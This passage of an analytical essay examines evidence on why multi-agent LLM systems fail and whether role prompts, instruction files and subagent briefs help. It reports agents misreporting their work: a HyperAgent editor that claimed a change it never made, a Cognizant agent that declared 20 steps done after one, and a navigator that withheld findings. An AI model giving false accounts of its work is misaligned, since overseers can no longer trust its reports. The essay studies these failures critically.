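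The taxonomy has no category for hallucination. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge it as a limitation of the models and concentrate on failures that better system design might prevent. Invented claims are therefore classified as other kinds of failure. In a HyperAgent run on the web framework Flask, the editor falsely reported changing a function, and the executor's test failed because the change was missing. The team labelled this as stopping too early. Readers therefore can't tell from the percentages how often agents invent facts, or whether written roles make this rarer.

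### A maths problem without an answer

One short AG2 run shows how much interpretation it takes to get from a label to a cause. The problem was about Monica, ribbon and gift bows, but it left out how much ribbon she had and how much each bow needed. The conversation was between an assistant that solves problems and a "math proxy agent". *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) points out that the proxy only executes code.

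The assistant correctly said that the problem could not be solved because it lacked the necessary figures, and gave examples of the information it needed. The proxy replied with a standard message telling it to continue and to put the answer in a box. The assistant repeated its explanation twice, apologising the second time, and the proxy sent the same message after each reply.

Cemri and colleagues labelled this run a failure to recognize when to stop, and noted that the assistant's solution was correct. The assistant's original instructions described three ways to solve a problem and required a boxed answer at the end. They didn't cover problems with no answer, so the assistant had no accepted way to finish.

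A better prompt could probably have prevented this failure. In a later version, the team told the assistant to put "None" in the box when data were missing. A programmer could also have fixed it without changing the prompt, by making the software stop after two replies without code, and neither fix involves giving agents clearer roles.

### Where the 79% comes from

The popular figure most likely comes from adding two categories. In an earlier version of the study, Cemri and colleagues attributed 41.77% of failures to "specification issues", their name then for the system-design category, and 36.94% to inter-agent misalignment, for a total of 78.7%. In the October 2025 version, the two categories add up to just under 77%.

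Most of the failures in this sum involve agents repeating themselves, losing their history, ignoring one another or acting against their own reasoning, which are not specification problems in any ordinary sense. Disobeying a written task or role accounts for 13.3% of failures. Adding every case in which an agent didn't know when to stop brings the total to 25.7%, though this generously assumes that clearer instructions would have prevented them all.

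Even a correct label shows only what happened in a run, not why. Cemri and colleagues give three possible reasons why agents disobey specifications: the design of the roles and workflow, a poor request from the user, and the limits of the model. In their Wordle example, they made the request more explicit by asking for a game without a fixed word bank, but ChatDev still produced a fixed list, along with new errors. They blame the way ChatDev interprets requests, but a weakness in GPT-4o would look the same. Giving the request to a single GPT-4o agent would help distinguish the two explanations.

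The runs with open models provide better evidence about causes, because ChatDev's role texts stay the same while the model changes. Each column below covers 100 runs and shows how many had each system-design failure.

| Failure | ChatDev, Qwen 32B | ChatDev, CodeLlama 7B | MetaGPT, Qwen 32B | MetaGPT, CodeLlama 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disobeying the task | 35 | 76 | 12 | 94 |
| Disobeying the role | 4 | 45 | 1 | 12 |
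| Repeating steps | 96 | 97 | 35 | 99 |
| Losing history | 1 | 46 | 0 | 23 |
| Not knowing when to stop | 94 | 97 | 3 | 76 |

Given the same ChatDev roles, CodeLlama disobeyed them in 45 runs and the larger Qwen model did so in four. CodeLlama's result is close to the overstepping rates of 43% to 46% that Zhou and colleagues measured in ChatDev with models of similar size. The 1.5% is consistent with those rates because it is a share of all failures rather than of runs, and it averages over models that differ greatly in how well they keep to a role.

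Agents repeated steps and failed to recognise when the work was finished in nearly every ChatDev run, with either model. With the Qwen model, agents failed to recognise the end of the work in 94 ChatDev runs but only three MetaGPT runs. A plausible reason is that ChatDev's agents have to agree that a conversation is over, whereas MetaGPT's agents hand over a document and move on. The two systems also have different role texts, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of wording.

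Closer obedience would not always have helped either. In another HyperAgent run, the navigator's job was to find the relevant code, but it also worked out a possible repair, then reported only the code to the planner. Cemri and colleagues labelled this as both disobeying the role and withholding information. A stricter specification might have avoided both labels by keeping the navigator from working out a repair, but the bug would still have been there.

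The misalignment labels need similar care. Ishfaq and Melo reread part of the Berkeley data to find cases in which one agent misjudged what another knew or intended. They excluded 258 AG2 runs because the agent's partner was the proxy that executes code, although they had individually checked only eight of those runs. Among 242 runs from other systems, they found 39 clear cases. They stopped labeling ChatDev runs after the first 13 because all 13 were ambiguous. In one, an agent ignored a requirement for a command-line program, but a ChatDev setting called `gui_design` was also a possible cause.

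### Rewritten prompts and changed workflows

Cemri and colleagues tried new prompts and a new workflow for each of two systems, ChatDev and AG2, and measured the results. This is a better test of what causes failures than labelling them.

| System and test | Original | New prompts | New workflow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (coding exercises) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
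| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 maths problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, 200 maths problems | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The new role prompts produced ChatDev's gain of 9.4 points, and the new workflow produced the gain of 15.6. Accounts of the 9.4-point gain differ, even within the paper. The introduction attributes it to a workflow adjustment that gave the CEO the final say, while a later section attributes it to better role specifications alone. The two descriptions overlap because, according to the appendix, the team wrote the rule about who may end a conversation into the role prompts, intending the new text to change the workflow.

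The rewritten prompts changed several things at once. They gave the CEO explicit authority to make final decisions and end conversations, specified whom the other roles report to, and told the tester to check edge cases and not settle for superficial ones. The tester's instruction sets a standard of work rather than a boundary between roles.

The closing line of each prompt also changed, which may have affected the results. Originally, the programmer, reviewer and tester all had to "write a response that appropriately solves the requested instruction". For a reviewer, that is close to an instruction to write the program. The new reviewer prompt ends with instructions to review the programmers' code, identify issues and suggest improvements. Cemri and colleagues did not test these changes separately.

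The new workflow turned ChatDev's one-way sequence of phases into a loop that ends only when the CTO confirms that the program satisfies all the reviews, or after a maximum number of rounds. The main text describes this change as an added check against the task's goals. The loop also allows more rounds of revision, and so more computation. A version with extra rounds but no CTO sign-off would have shown how much the check itself contributed.

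Both gains are uncertain because they come from only 32 programs. Successes rose from eight to 11 with the new prompts and from eight to 13 with the new workflow. Even in the most favourable case, where every program that worked before still worked afterwards, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.25 for the prompts and about 0.06 for the workflow, so chance remains a reasonable explanation, at least for the prompts. On HumanEval, where ChatDev already solved nine exercises in ten, the changes added less than two percentage points.

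The AG2 results are more reliable because the team repeated each test six times. The new prompt specified how to handle missing data and required the assistant to verify its answer in a separate section. The new workflow split the job among three agents with their own specifications: a problem solver without tools, a coder that works only in Python, and a verifier, which is the only agent that can end the conversation.

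With GPT-4, the better prompt raised accuracy by five points, while the three specialised roles added less than one, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, both changes helped by a similar amount (p = 0.03). The verifier's prompt also had the rule about missing data, so that rule alone can't explain the better prompt's gain with GPT-4. These results are discouraging for the claim that specialised roles keep a system on task, because better instructions within the original set-up did at least as well with both models.

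A system can have fewer labelled failures without giving more correct answers. Using o1's labels, Cemri and colleagues found that the new workflow reduced failures more than the new prompts did in both AG2 and ChatDev, but AG2's accuracy was never higher with the new workflow.

### Failures that groups recover from

Successful runs contain failures too. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, and concluded that some failures are more "fatal" than others. One such failure, not knowing when to stop, appeared in 10% of failed ChatDev runs, 11.1% of failed MetaGPT runs and no successful ones. Each percentage probably represents only two runs, out of about 20 failed ChatDev runs and 18 failed MetaGPT runs. MetaGPT disobeyed the task specification in a third of its successful runs but only a sixth of its failed ones. No run in this comparison was labeled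 as disobeying a role.

A much larger study, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), covers 3,211 failed debates between agents on medicine, finance, coding, ethics and other subjects. The agents ran on open models from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS 120B, usually in groups of three, five or seven. In most tasks, each agent first answered alone, then saw the others' answers and explanations and could revise its own, for up to five rounds.

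They also labelled 500 successful debates, and 91.2% contained at least one error. The errors that best distinguish failed debates from successful ones concern what the group does after a mistake.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping a wrong framing after a correction | 8% | 60% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Any coordination failure | 14% | 53% |
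| Any failure to recover | 37% | 94% |
| Any reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Any error in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, but holding on to a mistaken interpretation after someone had offered a better one was 7.5 times as common in failed debates.

Two features of the method probably exaggerate that contrast. First, a group that keeps its wrong framing to the end will nearly always answer wrongly, so the label partly restates the outcome. Second, the model that labelled the successful debates was not told how they had ended, while the prompt for the failed ones presupposed failure. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge this difference in labelling and interpret only the large gaps. The difference also makes the near-equality of reasoning errors less certain than it looks.

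They also tested whether explicit roles prevent failures by comparing set-ups on the same questions that differed in only one respect. The roles included an evidence reader, a sceptic, a verifier and a synthesiser. Roles had no detectable effect on the failure rate, early agreement, wrong framing or ignored corrections. Accuracy was also similar with and without roles. On ethics questions, both kinds of group averaged 61.5% across four group compositions. On financial questions, groups with calculators averaged 48.7% without roles and 46.7% with them.

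On two sets of questions that require several facts, retrieving evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Groups with roles also did far better on these sets than groups that saw only the question, but that is probably because they had access to evidence too.

This is useful evidence against the idea that giving one agent the role of sceptic makes a group sceptical. It applies less directly to an orchestrator with isolated subagents, because the debating agents read one another's answers and so were under pressure to agree. A subagent with a fresh context would not face that pressure. There was also less for role texts to specify here than in a long coding task. About 12% of the failed debates were labelled as having missing information or poor coordination caused by the division of roles or access itself.

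### Written procedures with newer models

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that newer models follow specifications better than GPT-4o or CodeLlama did. Jha and colleagues, who work at IBM Research, studied single agents that look for the cause of a fault in a computer network. Even Claude Opus 4.5, one of the stronger models they examined, abandoned its own stated plan in over half of cases. This resembles drift, but it isn't always a mistake, since new evidence can make a plan obsolete. They attribute it partly to that, and partly to agents forgetting earlier steps as their context grows or settling on a cause too soon.

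They also compared a procedure written into a prompt with the same procedure enforced by a program. The procedure starts from the components that have raised alerts and examines them one at a time. It marks each as the origin of the fault or a symptom, and revisits earlier judgements in light of new evidence. In the enforced version, a program chooses the next component, keeps the records, and calls the model only to judge individual components. In the written version, a single agent reads the procedure and must do all of this itself.

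Each version tried to diagnose 35 faults three times each. The table shows the average share of true causes that a version identified in at least two of its three attempts.

| Model | Ordinary agent | Procedure in the prompt | Procedure in code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 2.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 0.0% | 94.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

Every model was less reliable with the written procedure than with the ordinary agent setup, whose prompt already included a detailed six-phase workflow. But with the procedure, GPT-5.1 found the cause at least once in three attempts for 40% of faults, up from 22.9%. Jha and colleagues think that keeping track of the procedure while reasoning about the fault was too much for the models.

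Enforcement is probably not the only reason the code version did so well. Its program also gave the model the evidence for one component at a time, while the ordinary agent worked with everything it had collected. Separating the effect of enforcement from that of this form of context isolation would require testing a version with enforced steps but a single growing context.

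## Tests of the specification text: expert roles, instruction files and routing descriptions

The procedure that Jha and colleagues put into a prompt is one kind of text that a specification can contain. A specification can also supply facts the model lacks, such as where the courier contracts are. It can restrict or direct what the model does, such as with the instruction "do not edit pages" or a rule against taking over another agent's role. It can also give the model an identity, such as "you are a senior security engineer". Builders often write all three into one paragraph, and if the system improves, they can't tell which sentences helped.

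Several 2026 experiments change one kind of text and keep most of the system the same. Most of them use a single model or agent, so they show how the text affects the agent that reads it, but not how it affects a group of agents.

### Expert identities

*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts in which over 90% contained role or identity instructions.

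Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, tested whether giving a model an expert role makes it more accurate. Each of six open models answered the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 academic and professional subjects, with and without a prompt that assigned it an expert role.

| Model | No role | Expert role, in English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.6% | 75.4% |
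| Qwen3 8B | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1% | 61.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8% | 58.9% |

Five of the six scores changed by less than a point. Qwen3 32B gained 1.5 points, although it did worse with a role in 14 of the 57 subjects. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more, which fits the results for the four Qwen models. If that trend continues, a role label might help today's largest models slightly.

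The language of the role prompt made more difference than whether the model had one. Qwen3 8B scored 75.6% with the role in Chinese and 79.6% with it in Spanish. Both prompts named the same expert, so the expertise they described can't explain the difference.

Zhuang and colleagues think a role helps only when the model correctly understands the expert and the subject. To test this, they took seven subjects in which a simple role had lowered Qwen3 4B's score and gave the model a fuller description of each expert. The scores mostly recovered, but only two ended higher than they had been without a role. Some recovery was likely with any new wording, because they had picked subjects in which the first wording did badly.

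Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without an expert identity to 68.0% with the shortest description and 66.3% with the longest. As a possible explanation, they suggest that the added text pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. The two groups used different models and wording, which may be why one found almost no effect and the other found harm. Neither result gives a builder much reason to expect that calling a model an expert in its prompt will reduce factual errors.

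Expert-role labels change how answers read. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open questions on medicine, law, technology and other fields, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the anonymised answers out of five.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| General expert ("You are an expert economist") | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 |
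| Specialist role matched to the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 |

The specialist roles also produced longer answers, often with more caveats and technical terms. Their overall scores were slightly higher than with no role on advice questions (4.40 against 4.38) but lower on explanation questions (4.32 against 4.44). An orchestrator that reads only a subagent's report could easily mistake a longer, more technical answer for better work.

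*mimeo* (2026) comes closer to the work of a coding subagent. It tested agents on eight software-engineering tasks that call for judgement, including code review, debugging strategy and an incident postmortem. Some agents had a file compiled from a named expert's public material, and others had no such file. After correction for multiple comparisons, there was no statistically significant difference in the quality of their advice. These files contain far more than a job title, so the result suggests that a job title alone is unlikely to help either, although a test of this size could have missed a small effect.

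Rewriting the instructions in a role prompt looks more promising. *REprompt* (2026) replaced one agent's role prompt in MetaGPT at a time and left the others unchanged. Human assessors judged the resulting software better all round when the team leader or the architect had the new prompt. The new prompts changed the content of the instructions, so the improvement is little evidence of what role titles do.

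A role can also weaken during a long conversation. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues prompted two small models to take on occupations such as lawyer, professor and cashier, and held 18 conversations of 30 turns with each model. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the role. The average score fell from 2.37 in the first five turns to 2.19 in the last five for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 2.44 to 2.11 for Llama 3.1 8B.

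This is drift in the sense used here, and a role in the system prompt did not prevent it. Adding a representation of the role to the model's internal activations, along with the prompt, did not slow the decline either. The experiment involved no tools or other agents, so the rate of decline could be quite different in a coding run.

The best result from giving a model an identity is in safety. Hu and colleagues gave a model the role of "Safety Monitor" and tested it on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The model refused 53.2% of them without the role and 70.9% with the longest description of it. The shortest description produced only half of that gain. Models already learn to refuse such requests in training, and this role strengthens that tendency, so it works much like a restriction on what the model does.

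### Security requirements without a job title

None of these experiments tested the sentence "you are a senior security engineer". In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) tested an alternative, a paragraph of concrete security requirements that assigns no role.

He wrote descriptions of 100 web applications. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, built each application twice, once from the description alone and once with the security paragraph added. The rest of the prompt was byte-for-byte identical. The paragraph's requirements included parameterised database queries (which stop a visitor's input from running as a database command), salted password hashing, and protection against requests forged by another website.

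Automatic scanners reported a third fewer findings per application when the prompt included the paragraph (ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.71). The reduction was the same for both agents. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell by nearly half. Andročec did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of the findings, but he used the same scanners and settings on both versions.

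The paragraph had side effects. It roughly doubled the number of outside software packages the applications declared, and the number of high-severity warnings about known flaws in those packages also rose. Its demands for hashed passwords and secure sessions often led the agents to add login features to applications that had no user accounts. Even the prompt for an application that only had to greet visitors by the name they typed in contained these demands. The median time to build an application also rose, from 180 to 350 seconds with Claude Code and from 129 to 168 seconds with Codex.

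These results support the second function, directing what the model does. Models of this generation can almost certainly write parameterised queries already, so the paragraph probably worked as instructions rather than as new information.

A vaguer instruction had much less effect in *Broken by Default* (2026). Five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote code for 50 prompts with and without a system prompt telling them to apply security best practices, guard against integer overflow and produce production-ready code. With the system prompt, the average share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, or from 162 to 152 out of 250. Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse with the instruction, and errors in memory allocation hardly changed for any model.

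The difference between concrete requirements and general appeals may explain only part of the gap between the two experiments, which also used different models, programming tasks and methods of finding flaws.

Telling a subagent "you are a senior security engineer" would probably make its report more technical in language and perhaps more cautious, but not add security knowledge. A list of things to do or check would probably help more. Adding the job title to half of Andročec's prompts, with and without the security paragraph, would measure the title's own effect.

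### Instruction files for coding agents

Claude Code's subagents normally receive `CLAUDE.md` files, and the counterpart for other coding agents is `AGENTS.md`. These files usually combine facts about the project with rules for working on it, and rarely rely on giving the agent an identity.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, collected 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such a file. They ran four coding agents on each task in three conditions: without the file, with a file generated by the agent's own model, and with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

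| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2%, $1.15 | 65.2%, $1.33 | 70.3%, $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2%, $0.38 | 68.1%, $0.57 | 68.1%, $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3%, $0.18 | 50.7%, $0.20 | 55.8%, $0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B Coder | 45.7%, $0.13 | 47.1%, $0.15 | 53.6%, $0.15 |

On average, developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and model-written files lowered it by about two, but neither result differed significantly from having no file (p = 0.21 and 0.37). Developer-written files did significantly better than model-written ones (p = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues report this difference as 7%, a relative figure that corresponds to about four percentage points.

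They also tried model-written files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark drawn from popular Python projects. The success rate fell by half a percentage point on average, which chance could again easily explain. The files raised cost by 20% on these tasks and by 23% on their own 138 tasks.

The files affected what the agents did. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. Agents with a file also ran more tests, searched more and read more of the project, which explains much of the cost. Developer-written files increased GPT-5.2's reasoning tokens by 20%, and Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the additional instructions make a task harder.

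Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the instruction files did not help because most of their content is already available elsewhere in the project. Many include an overview of the code, for example, but agents with an overview did not reach the relevant files in fewer steps. To test this explanation, the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation and reran three of the agents. Model-written instruction files then improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

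This experiment is therefore the best evidence here for the first function, supplying facts. The same kind of file helped a little when it was the agent's only documentation, but not otherwise. The experiment is also good evidence that instructions change what an agent does, though following the file doesn't necessarily solve the task. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to leave out model-written files for now and to write down only what an agent needs and can't find in the project's main documentation, such as an unusual convention.

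A much smaller experiment with newer models gave a similar result. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, repeating each task three times per condition. Claude Code solved 53.3% without a context file and 55.6% with the file in the prompt. Codex solved 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. Khatri estimates that the experiment would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

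Khatri also read the runs that nearly passed. The agents had mostly failed at the programming itself, which no sentence in the file would have fixed. In one case, the agent implemented all of a required optimisation but introduced a bug.

One fact did appear to change how Claude worked. The file for a project called opshin includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude started the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt. The average run time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. Khatri found this pattern after the main analysis, in only a handful of tasks, so it could be chance. Still, the warning is a good example of a useful fact, because an agent would otherwise have to run the suite to learn how long it takes.

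### Descriptions that route the work

A subagent's description also supplies facts, but to the orchestrator, which would otherwise know little about its own subagents.

The technology company Cognizant tested such descriptions in an airline's customer-service system. It reports the test in *How to Make Agent Networks Reliable* (2026), an account of its own product, the neuro-san framework. In the airline system, each specialist agent answers from its own part of the policy documents. A "frontman" agent receives the customer's question and chooses specialists by their names and descriptions.

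Some specialists had no description, or had one only in their own instructions, where the frontman couldn't see it. The frontman then sent questions to every specialist or guessed from the names. Vague descriptions also caused errors. The description of the `Baggage_Info` agent was "Handles baggage related queries", which also covers a suitcase that goes missing after a flight, a question meant for another specialist. The new description lists size limits, weight limits and fees, and states that the agent does not cover problems after travel or unusual items such as bikes and firearms.

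Cognizant writes that the improvement in routing was "immediately visible" in its tests, but gives no figure for it. It does report a rise from 90% to 95% for repeated runs, but credits that to a different change, repeating the most important rules at the beginning and end of each agent's instructions. A rise of that size could easily be chance on 100 answers but would be convincing on several thousand.

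The team also removed website menus and cookie notices from the policy documents and sorted the text by topic, which could have improved the answers even with the old descriptions. The team's diagnosis is therefore plausible for this one system, but the team did not isolate the effect of the descriptions. A controlled test would keep the documents fixed, send the same questions many times under both sets of descriptions, and count how often each question reaches the right specialist.

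Another change addressed hallucination directly. Some specialist agents had skipped the document tool and answered from memory, giving confident but wrong or outdated policies. Their instructions had told them to use "the document tool". Cognizant replaced this phrase with the tool's exact name and the value to give it, and forbade the use of outside knowledge. It reports much more consistent tool use. Restricting where an answer may come from is a more believable way to reduce invented policies than calling the agent an airline expert.

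Cognizant also reports that telling agents what not to do worked better than telling them what to do, but its example doesn't isolate the effect of the prohibition. The old instruction was to keep policy documents "as-is" in the response, and the new one reads "NEVER paraphrase policy language; keep it as-is." This adds both a prohibition and capital letters while keeping the positive instruction, so either addition could explain the improvement.

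Cognizant's *Building & Debugging a Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a later system for preparing aircraft between flights, in which one agent received all 20 steps as a single set of instructions. The agent often stopped after the first successful step and then reported that all 20 were complete. Cognizant moved the steps to the top-level orchestrator, which could then check whether each one had happened. The design also requires a particular result from each critical action, such as a status containing "connected". Like Jha and colleagues' experiment, this case suggests that a long written procedure needs a check outside the text to confirm that the agent has followed it, though the evidence is again the company's own account.

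### One specification, rewritten

Suppose the owner of the online shop also has a subagent for security, with this specification:

```markdown
---
name: security-engineer
description: Senior security expert.
---

You are a world-class senior security engineer with 20 years of experience.
Review the code carefully and follow best practices.
```

Nearly all of this is identity. A version based on the experiments might look like this:

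```markdown
---
name: security-reviewer
description: Reviews code for login, payments and customer accounts. Use before such a change goes live. Does not fix code, check delivery times or test links.
tools: Read, Grep, Glob
---

The code in `old_cart/` looks unused but still serves wholesale customers.
The payment provider may send the same order twice.

Check that:
- database queries use parameters
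- the code hashes passwords with bcrypt or Argon2
- customers can open only their own orders
- forms that change data reject forged requests

Skip a check if the code has no such feature. Do not ask for new features.
For each problem, give the file, the line and the code that causes it.
If you did not open the relevant file, write "not checked".
```

The description now specifies when the orchestrator should call the subagent and which jobs belong elsewhere, as in Cognizant's baggage example. The two sentences about the old cart and the payment provider give facts that the subagent could not easily find in the code. If the project's documentation already contained these facts, Gloaguen and colleagues' results would suggest leaving them out.

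The checks follow Andročec's security paragraph. The line about skipping them is there because his agents added unneeded login systems. His agents were writing code, though, and a reviewer might respond differently to the same list. The last two lines restrict what the subagent may claim, which makes an invented problem easier to catch because the owner can open the file and look.

The job title was removed because the tests give little reason to think it improves accuracy. Putting it back would add only a few tokens, and might be worthwhile if customers read the reports and the owner wants them to sound like a specialist's.

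To test whether the rewrite helps, the owner could run both versions several times on each of 30 old changes with known security flaws, then count the real and invented flaws each version reports. Both versions would need the same tool list, and the original has none.

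## Anthropic's research system: what a complete brief to a subagent changes

The orchestrator writes a new brief each time it calls a subagent. The subagent starts with a fresh context, so it has to guess whatever the brief leaves out. Anthropic met this problem while building Research, a Claude feature in which several agents search at the same time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes what the early briefs lacked and what the team added. It also reports a large gain over a single agent, but much of that gain may not come from the briefs.

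### From question to cited report

In Anthropic's Research system, a lead agent orchestrates search subagents that work in parallel. The lead agent first plans its approach and saves the plan to memory outside its context, so it can still retrieve the plan if the context exceeds 200,000 tokens and the software truncates it. This should help against drift, although Anthropic doesn't report how often agents strayed with or without the saved plan.

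The lead agent then starts three to five subagents and gives each one a brief. Each subagent searches, assesses the results, looks for gaps and refines its next search, then returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to start more subagents, change its plan or stop. Anthropic reports that running subagents in parallel, and letting each use three or more tools at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

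Finally, a citation agent receives the documents and the report and finds where citations belong. Anthropic says this step ensures that every claim has a proper source, which is probably too optimistic because the agent starts only after the research has ended. If the report contains an invented figure, the agent may find nothing to support it, and Anthropic doesn't explain what happens then. Human testers did find hallucinated answers to unusual questions. Anthropic also had a language model score the answers, including on whether claims matched their sources, but it doesn't report scores with and without the citation step.

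In June 2025, the lead agent had to wait for a group of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect any of them midway. The subagents couldn't coordinate with one another either. A subagent that misread its brief would therefore continue in the wrong direction until it reported back.

### What the early briefs left out

Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Agents also searched endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted one another with too many updates.

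Other problems came from short briefs. The lead agent would write something like "research the semiconductor shortage", and the subagents had to guess the rest. In one case, a subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

The team found many such failures by watching agents work step by step with the system's real prompts and tools. It concluded that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear task boundaries. Because the lead agent writes the briefs, Anthropic changed that agent's standing instructions to teach it to include these parts.

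To stop the lead agent from starting too many subagents, the team added rules that match effort to difficulty:

| Type of question | Agents | Tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple fact | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10, with clearly divided responsibilities | Not specified |

Anthropic says it gives numbers because agents are poor at judging how much effort a task deserves. The lead agent still has to decide what kind of question it has, so it can follow the rules but use the numbers meant for a different kind.

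Subagents tended to begin with long, specific queries that returned few results, so the team also told them to start with short, broad queries and then narrow down. Testers noticed that agents often chose pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs. Adding rules about source quality helped, and may also have reduced factual errors. However, a claim copied from a bad website is not a hallucination in the sense used here, because a source supports it.

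### One question, two briefs

Suppose a user asks why carmakers are short of chips in 2025 and whether the causes are the same as in 2021. The lead agent decides on three subagents. With the vague brief from Anthropic's example, each of them receives this:

```text
Research the semiconductor shortage.
```

A complete brief for one of the three might look like this (the example is invented):

```text
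Objective: Find out which types of chip carmakers are short of
in 2025, and what caused each shortage.

Output: One finding per line, with the source, its date and the
sentence that supports it. If you find no support, write "not found".

Tools and sources: Use web search. Start with short, broad queries.
Prefer company filings and industry statistics to news summaries.

Boundaries: Cover the 2025 shortage in the car industry only. Another
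subagent covers 2021, and a third covers plans for new chip factories.
Stop after 15 tool calls.
```

The vague brief leaves out which year and industry the user cares about. One subagent researches 2021. The other two research 2025 and run much the same searches, because they use the same model and have the same instruction. The lead agent receives one report on 2021 and two overlapping reports on 2025, none of which covers new factories. It may also treat the two matching reports as independent confirmation even if both rest on the same web page, which would make an error on that page look better supported than it is.

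The objective in the complete brief specifies the year and industry. The boundaries describe what the other subagents are doing, so the subagent can ignore a long article about 2021 without leaving a gap. The limit on tool calls ends the search if the statistics don't exist.

The output format is the part most likely to affect hallucination, because it requires a supporting sentence for every finding and accepts "not found" as an answer. As with `policy-checker`, someone still has to check the answer against the source.

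A complete brief can also pass on the lead agent's own mistakes. If carmakers have enough chips in 2025 but can't get them through customs, the subagent will follow its objective and look for a shortage that doesn't exist. A vaguer brief might have left it free to notice the customs problem.

### What the 90.2% measures

On Anthropic's internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the work among its subagents and the system found the answer, while the single agent failed with slow, sequential searches. Anthropic doesn't publish the underlying scores. The 90.2% is presumably relative, so it could mean a rise from 20 points to 38 or from 40 to 76.

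The gain required many more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent.

Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests how well agents find hard-to-locate information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem.

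The 80% figure and the 90.2% gain come from different tests, so they don't show that tokens produced 80% of the gain and briefs at most the rest. An agent that finds a promising lead may also use more tokens because it is succeeding. Three subagents that run the same search can use as many tokens as three that run different searches, but they find much less. A good brief could prevent this duplication and improve results for the same number of tokens, which an analysis of token counts would not show.

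None of these figures compares a vague brief with a complete one. The 90.2% figure compares the finished system with a single agent, so it reflects the combined effect of the briefs, parallel search, fresh contexts and extra tokens. The extra tokens in particular may explain the difference. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes an experiment in which a single agent mostly matched or beat a team that used the same amount of computation.

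Anthropic's best figure on wording comes from a test in which an agent tried a flawed tool dozens of times, then rewrote the tool's description to help others avoid the same mistakes. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. This measures the effect of text more directly, but only on speed, not on drift or invented facts.

A similar test of briefs would be fairly easy to run. In half the runs, the software could cut each of the lead agent's briefs to its first sentence before passing it on. The number of subagents, their tools and their token limits would stay the same. The experimenter could then count repeated searches, departures from the user's question and unsupported claims.

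### Cognition's objection

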